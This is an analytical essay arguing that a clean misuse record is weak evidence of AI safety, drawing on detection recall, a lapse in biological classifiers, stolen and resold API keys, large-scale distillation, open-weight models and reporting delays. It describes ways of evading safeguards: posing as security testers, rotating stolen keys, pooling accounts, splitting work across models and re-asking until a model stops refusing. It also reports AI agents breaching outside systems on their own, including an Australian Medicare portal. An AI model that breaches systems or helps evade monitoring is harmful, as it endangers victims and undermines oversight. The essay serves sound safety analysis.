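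After linking the activity, someone has to decide whether it amounts to a case. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives the actors it tracks their own Generative Threat Group designations and presents a selection of cases. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed the criteria its new enterprise system will use to classify something as a cyberattack or as unsafe. "We observed no misuse" could therefore mean that no classifier flagged anything, that reviewers dismissed every flag, or that investigators found nothing serious enough to open a case. A company could also say it truthfully if it had thousands of unresolved flags but no open cases.

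### Measured recall

Recall is hard to measure on real traffic because the provider would have to know how much misuse it missed. Researchers usually avoid this problem by writing the harmful requests themselves, so they know the correct label for each one. Planted tests on a live service work the same way.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (July 2025) applied this method to commercial products that companies buy to screen the prompts sent to their chatbots. The test set contained harmless, borderline and harmful requests across 11 categories of harm. Some requests were direct and others used jailbreaks from three families. The specialised products recognised some familiar jailbreaks but did badly on much else. Some detected close to none of the direct harmful requests, or close to none of the jailbreaks of an unfamiliar type. Asking a general-purpose language model whether the request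 was harmful worked much better.

The same models were worse at refusing harmful requests than at identifying them. Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the requests that it had correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. So a provider may be able to detect harmful requests that its model fails to refuse if it separately asks the model whether they are harmful.

The study shows that a deployed filter can do well on the attacks its makers thought of while catching almost none of another kind. We therefore learn very little about *d*, the chance of detection, from a developer's statement that it has classifiers. The results don't measure the recall of OpenAI's or Anthropic's own monitoring, because the products came from other companies, the test used single requests instead of long campaigns, and the large developers have built stronger systems since.

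Less systematic evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's figures for losses in the second stage of its internal monitoring are among the few that a large developer has released, and they concern the behaviour of models. A METR staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in that monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, the staff member found several new ones, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. thezvi adds that none was as severe as the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. He found this reassuring at first, but changed his mind on reflection.

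He also observes that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. If Anthropic calculated recall from the jailbreaks those other channels found, the figure would therefore be too high for attackers as skilled as the institute. This doesn't establish how many attackers outside government are that skilled.

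### Eleven months without biological classifiers

All these losses occur while the monitoring is working, but a large part of it was not working for the 133 million contractor exchanges that Anthropic ran without biological classifiers between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web traces the fault to a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and the logging of flags. Anthropic wrote in the August report that traffic that should have raised an alarm "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

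Most of the roughly 50,000 contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about (individuals or small groups with limited resources). Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer.

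During those eleven months, the absence of flags from these platforms provided no evidence about misuse. The log would have been empty whether or not anyone was asking for help with a weapon, so the likelihood ratio was exactly 1. The empty log should have been a sign that logging wasn't working, because red-teamers were deliberately asking for dangerous things on the same platforms, and a working log would have filled up with their requests.

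After discovering the fault, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 go through every message that people had sent during the eleven-month period and flag harmful biological content. This was possible only because the company still had the transcripts. With a 30-day retention limit, it could have searched only about the last month.

Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have served good or bad purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse. ai.rud.is gives the same account of the fault and the 62 transcripts, and the same totals for people and exchanges.

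Setting most of the red-teaming aside was reasonable, since Anthropic was paying people to ask those questions. But by Anthropic's own account of how an attacker might have got in, a red-teaming job would also have been the best cover. If the 30 transcripts were a random sample of the 378, finding nothing in them is compatible with a problem in up to about 10% of the 378, or some 35 transcripts. Even reading them all might not show whether an attacker was involved, because a red-teamer and an attacker could type the same words.

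The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of misuse across the whole search. We count people rather than exchanges because one person's exchanges are not independent trials. If the search found no misuse among 50,000 people and would have caught anyone who misused the models, the upper bound is 3/50,000, or 6 in 100,000, which is three people in this group. If the search had a recall of only 20%, the bound rises to 30 in 100,000, or 15 people. Nobody has published the recall. A general-purpose model reading for harmful biology would probably catch someone who openly asked how to spread a disease, but might well miss someone who asked only for help with laboratory technique.

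Even the lower bound applies only to contractors, who are not a sample of attackers, so we can't use it to judge what the unfiltered model could do for an attacker. It is some evidence of how much harm this particular fault did, and I think Anthropic is probably right that the harm was small.

Its argument relies partly on the conversations being short, since a weapon project should need sustained help. thezvi accepts that long use is more dangerous but doubts that it is necessary, since a person might be stuck on one problem that a single answer could solve. A long project could also be split into short conversations. The average of about 2,660 exchanges per person leaves plenty of room for this, and a reviewer would have to link the conversations to see the project.

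In a second incident on the same platforms, some contractors went beyond their assigned work. A few people at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call the models directly. They could reach Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. The access path was open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them.

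Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the path the same day. The several weeks are a better guide to how well the company was watching than the 90 minutes, which measure how fast it responds once it knows. The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights (the files that make up a model) or reached customer data. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi agrees that a biological weapon is an unlikely explanation and would worry more about someone using the answers to train a rival model.

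The difference between finding nothing and not looking also matters for incidents other than misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later search for cases in which models had themselves reached the open internet. Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer examination and in August found an incident from January. Until then, it had no such incident on record for January because nobody had done the search.

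In the case of the contractors, Anthropic also revised its earlier assessment. Its February *Risk Report* had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and had listed real-time classifiers among the protections. The company now rates the risk for that period as low, one step higher, and admits that in February it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It revised the rating even though its search had found no clear misuse. This seems right to me, because the fault meant that the protections covered less than Anthropic had believed, and there could be other faults like it.

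The February argument from the absence of public universal jailbreaks has the same weakness. Anthropic's searchers could have read every criminal forum and still missed this fault, because nobody on the affected platforms needed a jailbreak. If thezvi heard that someone had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided the classifiers altogether.

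## Misuse through services and models that nobody monitors

Even perfect monitoring would cover only the traffic that reaches a provider's own servers, and the provider can easily link that traffic to an attacker only if the attacker uses their own account. Attackers with the most to hide have the most reason to avoid those servers or use someone else's account. Careful attackers therefore seem rarer than they are, because the attackers a provider observes are not a representative sample.

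Suppose that 90 careless groups and ten careful ones misuse a model. The provider has a 50% chance of catching each careless group and a 2% chance of catching each careful one, so it catches about 45 of the 100 on average. If it assumed that this 45% rate applied to every group, it would estimate the chance of missing all ten careful groups at about 0.2%, when the actual chance is about 82%. The error matters most for catastrophic misuse, because someone planning a mass killing has far more reason to hide than someone sending spam.

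Some published cases came to light partly because the attackers were careless. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes hackers working for the Iranian state who asked Gemini for help with a program that contained the address of their control server and an encryption key. This helped Google disrupt their wider campaign. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), says that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, while more skilled users make their requests look harmless.

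Some skilled attackers keep using monitored services, however. Anthropic also found that a group whose methods matched those of Russian state hackers had used Claude at every stage of its operations against Ukrainian and other European targets. Such groups presumably find the model useful enough to risk discovery.

An attacker who wants to avoid attention can keep using the same model under someone else's name, which lowers *d*, the chance that anybody detects the misuse. The attacker can also switch to a model that nobody monitors. This lowers *a*, the expected number of misuse events from a dangerous model, because misuse of another model doesn't count towards this one's record. Both lower *m*, the expected number of visible reports, so the absence of reports becomes weaker evidence that the model is safe.

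### Stolen keys and resold access

Anyone who steals a company's API key can use the model as if they were that company. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They took AI keys during several break-ins and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking political hacker also ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The hacker's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the real owners. The hacker broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets.

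According to Anthropic, a criminal with a stolen key can sell it, run their own work at the owner's expense, and make the owner look responsible. The misplaced blame most weakens a clean record as evidence of safety, because the provider sees a paying customer with a known name and a long history, and has to notice that some of the requests don't fit. If the provider has exempted that customer from some classifiers, the thief may get the exemption too. The three weeks and the month come only from cases that Anthropic eventually found, so they don't show how long a thief could use a key that nobody noticed was stolen.

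Instead of stealing a key, attackers can buy access from a reseller, who may use stolen keys or accounts opened with false details. According to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), one group linked to China used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single connection. Another tried to use a program that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Google warns that pooling accounts this way can hide each user's traffic pattern from safety monitoring.

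Pooling makes misuse harder to understand even when a monitor reads some of it. If a user spreads 1,000 exchanges evenly over 100 accounts, a monitor that samples traffic at random is as likely to read at least one of them as if they all came from one account. But a reviewer who looks up the account behind the sampled exchange finds only ten of the user's exchanges, possibly mixed with those of other people.

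Resellers often keep their customers' conversations. Anthropic reports that some sell them to AI companies as training data, and that the Chinese developer MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations. A record of the misuse may therefore exist, but the reseller has no reason to search it for weapons projects, and would have to admit to running an illicit business to report any it found.

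Criminals could buy Xanthorox, a tool advertised as a private AI running on its own servers. Google's investigators found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and disabled the accounts behind it. In the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), they conclude that criminals struggle to build their own models and depend on mature ones. Xanthorox is evidence that some attackers want an unmonitored model, and that some who think they have one are still using a monitored service.

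### 151 million exchanges through false accounts

The largest known case of hidden access involved copying a model through distillation rather than attacking anyone. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, which is normal when the stronger model's owner agrees. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, collected Claude's written reasoning through more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool.

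Anthropic made the attribution itself, and it competes with Alibaba, the company it accuses. LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks, conventional weapons development* reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

This campaign shows that people whom Anthropic bars from its service can use it on an enormous scale under false names. If malicious users could get in the same way, finding few of them among the registered customers would be little reassurance. The case doesn't show that hidden users escape detection, since Anthropic caught the campaign. But large-scale copying is easy to notice because thousands of accounts send similar requests with the same fixed instruction to write out the reasoning. A weapons project of 1,000 exchanges would be about one part in 150,000 of the same traffic, with no repeated instruction to give it away.

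Hidden access can also bring a provider requests from people who don't know they are using its model. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of camera footage of a particular person. This customer had chosen a Chinese model, but the request still ended up in an American company's logs. Most attackers who switch to another company's model probably won't have their requests passed back to the original provider, so that provider can't rely on seeing their misuse.

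### Work split between models

A user can divide a project among providers so that none of them sees enough to recognise the harm. Anthropic found a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the "people". Claude's characters talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the real workers the studio mixed in, and an image model made the profile pictures. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic could not see the deception or the charges to users in any single exchange.

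Suppose a provider that sees a whole project has a 50% chance of recognising it as misuse, while one that sees only a third of it has a 5% chance. If the user splits the work among three such providers, whose chances are independent, the probability that at least one recognises it falls from 50% to 14%. If none does, all three can truthfully report observing no misuse. Providers can regain some of the lost chance of detection by sharing findings, as Anthropic did when it passed its findings on the dating apps to the other companies involved.

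Splitting also lets a user send each request to whichever model will accept it. One platform for biologists, for example, was built to send a request to a competitor's model when Claude refused it. The refusal then appears in Anthropic's records as a success for the safeguards. If the other model helps, nobody records that help as misuse unless the competitor is looking for it.

### Open-weight models and the problem of tracing them

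Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Training the model to refuse still has some effect, but people who have the model's weights can often reverse it easily. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

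The best-documented attack with an open-weight model is LameHug, a program that stole documents from Ukrainian officials' computers. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found it after receiving reports on 10 July 2025 of suspicious emails that appeared to come from ministry officials (The Hacker News, 2025). Once running, the program prompted a Qwen model to write the commands for collecting information and files from the victim's machine. Google Threat Intelligence Group called it the first malware it had seen querying a language model in a live operation, and attributed it to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. CERT-UA made the same link with moderate confidence, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*.

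LameHug contacted a copy of the model hosted by Hugging Face, a company that offers thousands of models online, rather than a private copy. The security firm Cato Networks, whose analysis appears in the AI Incident Database, counted about 270 Hugging Face access tokens used by the program, which Google thinks were probably stolen. Hugging Face could therefore receive the requests, but they were only for commands to list a computer's settings and copy office documents, which a system administrator might also want. The investigation began with the victims' emails.

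Investigators could name the model because the program had to contact it during the attack, and so contained the model's name and the requests. If the attackers had run the same model on their own machine beforehand and pasted the commands it generated into the program, the theft would have worked in much the same way, but the program would not have mentioned Qwen. LameHug is therefore good evidence that attackers use open-weight models but poor evidence of how often they do, because investigators are much more likely to identify the model in attacks built like this one.

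Without such a reference, investigators have to infer from style that AI was used. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a criminal group's program for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, and Google concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped. Google did not believe the model was Gemini but did not identify which model it was. The case therefore counts as AI misuse but doesn't appear in any particular model's record.

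When a model runs on a monitored service, an outside tip can lead investigators to the evidence. A group that investigates Russian influence operations tipped off Anthropic about a propaganda network in the Central African Republic, and Anthropic could then examine the account and see what Claude had written for it. A privately run model has no such account, so the police would need to seize the computer before its owner wiped it, find the model and the conversations, and work out whether the answers had made a difference. The owner may also have altered the model or downloaded someone else's altered copy, so it might be unclear whose model it was.

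Misuse is harder to trace to a model when it involves biological weapons, because a culture of bacteria contains no record of the prompts that helped someone grow it. Everyone would notice a large attack, but perhaps no one would discover that a model had helped. "No attack has been traced to this open-weight model" is therefore a much weaker claim than "no attack has happened". People rely on the second claim when they say that years of open-weight releases have brought no catastrophe.

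### What an attacker gives up by leaving

The strongest models are closed, meaning that users can reach them only through a service, so an attacker who wants privacy usually has to accept a weaker model. The size of the gap affects how many attackers will leave monitored services. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks and one released just under seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, was six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

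Epoch AI estimated that open models have trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap may be nearer eight months, because public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two, according to *How far behind are open models?*. Benchmarks can also overstate the gap, according to the same analysis, because some outside companies that host open models run them badly, which lowers the models' scores.

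A few months can make a large difference when closed models are improving fast. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated break-in with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code they like, while the best models achieved it in about half of their attempts. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten tries, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into.

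Leaving can also save money. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for the developers' own services, where the developer can see the requests. Someone who wants to keep their requests private has to pay for suitable hardware and know how to run it.

Attackers whose tasks need only last year's level of ability give up very little by downloading a model, so they will tend to leave monitored services. If a task needs the strongest model, the attacker has to use a monitored service and will look for a stolen API key or a reseller. These figures don't show how much an attacker seeking biological weapons would give up by downloading a model, because AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

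### If attackers leave, are the safeguards working?

A developer can reply that if attackers avoid its service because it monitors them, its safeguards are working and it contributes little to the harm. There is direct evidence that safeguards can drive people away. Anthropic reports that staff at Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable and gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic observed the attempt, its failure and the decision to leave. This is better evidence than an absence of flags, which would look the same whether attackers had left, had hidden successfully or had never existed.

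Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker than Fable's. So some of the misuse that Fable's safeguards kept out moved to an older Anthropic model. Such moves may partly explain why Fable is nearly absent from Anthropic's published misuse cases. A developer claiming that it contributes little to harm has to count the misuse of all its models, not just the best-protected one.

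A developer should also count what others make from its models. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Zhipu tried to copy Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI now ranks as the best open-weight model at hacking. Nobody has established how much of that ability came from copying. If much of it did, attackers who leave a monitored service for GLM-5.3 may still be using some of the monitored model's abilities, but without the monitoring.

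Even when a developer's model contributes almost nothing to misuse, the world may be only a little safer. Suppose that ten groups are each planning an attack and have a 1% chance of success without AI, 4% with the best open-weight model and 5% with the best closed one. If the closed model's safeguards drive all ten groups to the open one, the expected number of successful attacks falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The closed model then contributes nothing, but AI still raises the expected number from 0.1 to 0.4. Once open-weight models reach the level of today's closed ones, the safeguards on today's models will no longer make any difference to these groups. The safeguards therefore only delay the groups' access to that level of capability, and AISI thinks defenders should use the delay to prepare. That can be valuable for computer networks, where a few months is long enough to fix many known weaknesses.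 It is less clear how much a hospital or a vaccine manufacturer could do in that time.

The deterrence reply can therefore support a claim that one monitored service, with its present safeguards, does little harm, but like a record of blocked attempts, it doesn't support the claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability. If anything, Zhipu's interest in Fable suggests that people experienced with these models thought Fable had something worth taking.

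The difference between monitored and unmonitored use matters most when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. A year without observed misuse on a monitored service doesn't show that releasing the weights is safe, because the monitoring may have kept attackers away. Once the weights are public, those attackers can use the model unobserved, and the developer can't take it back if it turns out that the safeguards had been preventing misuse.

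## Delays between misuse, discovery and disclosure

Misuse takes time to enter the record, even when someone eventually finds it. A model released in July may have a clean record in October because nobody misused it, or because investigators are still working on the first cases. The reporting delay is the time between an act of misuse and when it appears in the record being consulted. This delay determines *v*, the share of detectable events that are already visible.

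The delay between misuse and disclosure consists of the time it takes to discover the misuse, establish what happened, and publish the findings. How long discovery takes depends mostly on how careful the attacker is and how well the provider monitors use. Establishing what happened depends on investigators. Whoever owns the findings decides when to publish them, and may have reasons to wait.

### Dated cases

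In 2025, Anthropic disclosed two intrusion campaigns and gave enough dates to measure part of the delay. In one, a criminal stole data from organisations and extorted money from them. The other was a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) states that the company detected the spying in mid-September, spent ten days mapping it, and published its account in November. The report doesn't give a date for the first intrusion. The spies had told Claude that they were security testers, and Anthropic concedes that this let them avoid detection long enough to launch the campaign. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, dates the campaign to September, but that may only be the month Anthropic found it.

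The month in which Anthropic discovered the extortion campaign is uncertain. Its account, published on 27 August 2025, mentioned at least 17 possible victims "in just the last month". The Hacker News (2025) placed the operation in July, but Anthropic's November report dates the discovery to June. Anthropic therefore published between one and three months after the discovery.

In two cases from 2026, AI agents broke into systems on their own. Neither was misuse, so they are relevant here only for their dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs one case from emails that the Australian government released. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, early on 19 June (18 June in California). OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed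 the responsible agency on 10 September, and the agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The government told the public on 24 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In the other case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April.

| Case | Act to discovery | Discovery to confirmed case | Confirmation to publication |
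|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 (misuse) | Unknown | One to three months, including publication | Included in the previous column |
| Spying campaign, 2025 (misuse) | Unknown | About 10 days | About 7 weeks |
| Medicare portal, 2026 (action by an AI agent) | Up to 54 days | 34 days | 9 days |
| Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 (actions by AI agents) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; up to four months for all three parts |

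In the Medicare case, up to 54 of the 97 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, even though the agent was its own and it had the records. The government's systems had not detected the breach, and the prime minister said the investigation would examine why. Developers probably monitor their public services more closely than their internal runs, which could shorten the delay. But people who misuse a public service also try to hide, and the time to discovery is missing for both misuse campaigns.

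### Correcting for events not yet reported

Insurers face the same problem at the end of every year. Some customers have had accidents that they haven't reported yet, and the insurer must set money aside for these "incurred but not reported" claims. It estimates their number from how much the claim totals for earlier years grew after those years ended. If year-end totals were typically 57% of the eventual totals, an insurer with 570 reported claims should expect about 1,000 and reserve money for the other 430.

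Epidemiologists use nowcasting to estimate how many people have recently fallen ill when many of the reports have not yet arrived. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied it to AI incidents in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They estimated the distribution of reporting delays from past incidents, then raised the counts for recent months to account for the incidents they expected to be missing.

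We can calculate that share for a model of any age if we assume that misuse is steady and that delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of μ months. An event *x* months old is then still unreported with probability exp(−x/μ). At the end of a period of T months, some events are T months old and others have only just happened. Averaging over all of them gives

v = 1 − (μ/T) × (1 − exp(−T/μ)).

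The table uses an average delay of six months and ten detectable events a month.

| Months since release | Detectable events so far | Visible so far | Share visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 8% |
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 21% |
| 12 | 120 | 68 | 57% |
| 24 | 240 | 181 | 75% |

Suppose people misuse two models equally often. The one released three months ago has about two visible cases per month of use, and the one released a year ago has nearly six. The older model's rate is 2.7 times as high only because its misuse has had more time to surface. The exact ratio depends on the assumption that delays are exponentially distributed, but if misuse is steady and the delays are alike, a newer model will have fewer visible cases per month on average. A fairer comparison would set the new model's record against what people knew about the old model when it was three months old.

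When misuse is reported late, an absence of reports is weaker evidence that a model is safe. An insurer can correct for late claims by dividing the number reported so far by the share it expects to have been reported, but this correction leaves a count of zero unchanged. The delay has to be included instead in the probability that a dangerous model would produce no reports. Suppose a dangerous model would produce five detectable events on average in its first three months, and an observer initially gives a 50% probability that the model is dangerous. With instant reporting, the chance of seeing no events from a dangerous model would be 0.7%, and seeing none would lower the observer's probability of danger to less than 1%. If reports took six months on average, only 21% of the events, or about one of the five, would be visible by the end of the three months. The chance of seeing none would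 then be 34%, and the observer's probability of danger would fall only to 26%.

If the observer waits another six months, 71% of the events from those first three months should have surfaced. If there is still no report from that period, the probability of danger falls to about 3%. Delay also raises the upper bound from the rule of three, to 3/(n × d × v). At three months, this bound is nearly five times as high as it would be with no delay.

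The six-month average is an assumption, since nobody has published a distribution of delays for the misuse of language models. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days, close to six months, for incidents with autonomous vehicles, but the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. I expect delays for serious misuse to be closer to the vehicle figure, or longer, because someone who breaks into a network or grows a pathogen wants to stay unnoticed, while a deepfake usually has to reach an audience to have an effect.

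The exponential distribution may also underestimate how many old incidents are still unreported. Abraham and colleagues got a better fit to their data with a log-normal distribution, in which many reports arrive quickly but a few take years. Their fitted curve for vehicles implies a median delay of about 17 days, with roughly 7% of incidents still unreported after two years, compared with only about 1% under an exponential curve with a mean of 170 days.

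Estimates based on recent cases understate the delay, because cases with long delays are not yet visible. In the worked example, the cases visible after a year would have an average delay of less than three months, although the true average is six. The published campaigns of 2025 may have unusually short delays for the same reason. Insurers largely avoid this bias by using years old enough that nearly all claims have arrived. AI developers have few such years to use, because last year's delays may not apply to this year's models and monitoring.

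Nowcasting also can't account for events that will never be reported. Insurance customers have a good reason to report an accident, since they want the payout. People who know about AI misuse often have no such reason, and some have a reason to keep quiet.

### Cases that never reach the record

Developers choose most of what the public learns about misuse on their services. Anthropic introduced its August 2025 report as "several recent examples" of misuse, so readers can't tell from it how many cases the company left out. Developers can have good reasons to leave cases out. Wei and Heim (2026) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that sharing information about security weaknesses, and perhaps about misuse, carries risks. But developers may also worry about their reputation or regulation. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns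 and Unknown Unknowns* that developers know far more than regulators about the harms of their products, and that even a legal duty to report may bring only superficial compliance if reporting is against a company's interests.

An Australian official, citing press coverage, wrote that OpenAI had set itself targets of publishing AI security incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure" and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. These targets can speed up publication, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready. Victims can also delay publication. In the Medicare case, the agency's security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

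Many victims don't know that AI was involved, so they can't report it. The spies in the 2025 campaign relied mostly on standard open-source tools for testing security, and a victim who found traces of those tools would have had little reason to suspect that Claude was involved. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, whose managers saw only the finished work. Anthropic found many of the workers' accounts through public reporting and intelligence that others shared privately.

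Medical researchers have had decades to measure a similar problem, the under-reporting of drug side effects. Doctors in many countries can report suspected side effects to a national authority, and researchers can compare these reports with the side effects they find in patients' records. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of such comparisons, as summarised in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, found 37 studies from 12 countries with 43 estimates. The median estimate was that 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

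If misuse were reported at the same rates as drug side effects, a clean record would be very weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, it would be consistent with up to 3/0.06, or 50, unseen events at a recall of 6%, and up to 20 at 15%. These rates are not estimates for AI. A provider with automatic monitoring may detect much more on its own service because it doesn't depend on doctors filling in forms. However, people who misuse a model can try to avoid detection, a problem that doesn't arise with side effects.

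Severe harms can go unreported too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away. Over six years, doctors reported only 4% of 674 episodes to the national monitoring programme. Yet at one Australian centre, reports were filed for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Reporting rates evidently vary widely between institutions, so an AI developer can't assume that a high rate found elsewhere applies to misuse of its own model.

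Drug regulators can tolerate low reporting rates because they use the reports mainly to spot new dangers. A few dozen reports of an unusual reaction may be enough to start an investigation, even if hundreds more cases go unreported. Using an absence of misuse reports to show that an AI model is safe requires a much higher reporting rate.

### Public incident databases

Anyone can check developers' accounts against a public database such as the AI Incident Database. Volunteers submit incidents to it, mostly from press coverage. Wei and Heim consider such databases a good first step but find that they lack industry support and often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society.

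For misuse on commercial services, the database often isn't independent of what companies report about themselves. Its entry on the 2025 extortion campaign includes The Hacker News' *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Cyberattacks Automating Theft and Extortion Across Critical Sectors* (2025), a news story about Anthropic's report. If Anthropic hadn't disclosed the campaign, the entry probably wouldn't exist. The entry also combines the extortion with the North Korean job scheme and a sale of ransomware, so three operations count as one incident.

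California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Abraham and colleagues tested the database by comparing its incidents involving autonomous vehicles with these reports from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the companies reported as many as 22 collisions. It recorded no incidents in 54% of the months, although according to the study the companies reported at least one collision every month.

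The researchers then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", first using the database and then using the mandatory reports. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have given 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was therefore

(15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) ≈ 0.062.

Late reporting doesn't explain the mismatch, because the researchers found no significant correlation even when they shifted the two series against each other by up to six months in either direction. Press attention explains some of it. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero, but incidents in the database rose because the suspension was in the news.

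The kappa measures agreement about phases, so it doesn't give the share of crashes that the database missed. Many of the collisions were presumably too minor for a newspaper, and the database also includes incidents outside California. It may well cover fatal accidents better. The study also has some inconsistencies, such as counting 85 months in a period of 74. Even so, the database looked clean for more than half of the period while cars kept colliding. These collisions involved known companies' cars on public streets, so they were much easier to notice than misuse of a chatbot.

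The number of incidents in a database is hard to interpret even when it isn't zero. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates three things that raw counts mix together: how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. California also collects data on the miles self-driving cars drive, so researchers can at least account for use. There is no comparable public figure for misuse, because developers don't publish how many people tried to get dangerous help.

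Abraham and colleagues think that experts can still learn from the database by reading the incidents instead of counting them. From the entries alone, they identified when Waymo and Cruise arrived on California's roads and when Cruise withdrew. This is a weak test, since they presumably already knew the history. They call the phase in which a type of harm has no recorded incidents "No Evidenced Occurrence", and warn readers not to take it as evidence that the harm is absent.

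### What the law requires

According to Wei and Heim, China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025.

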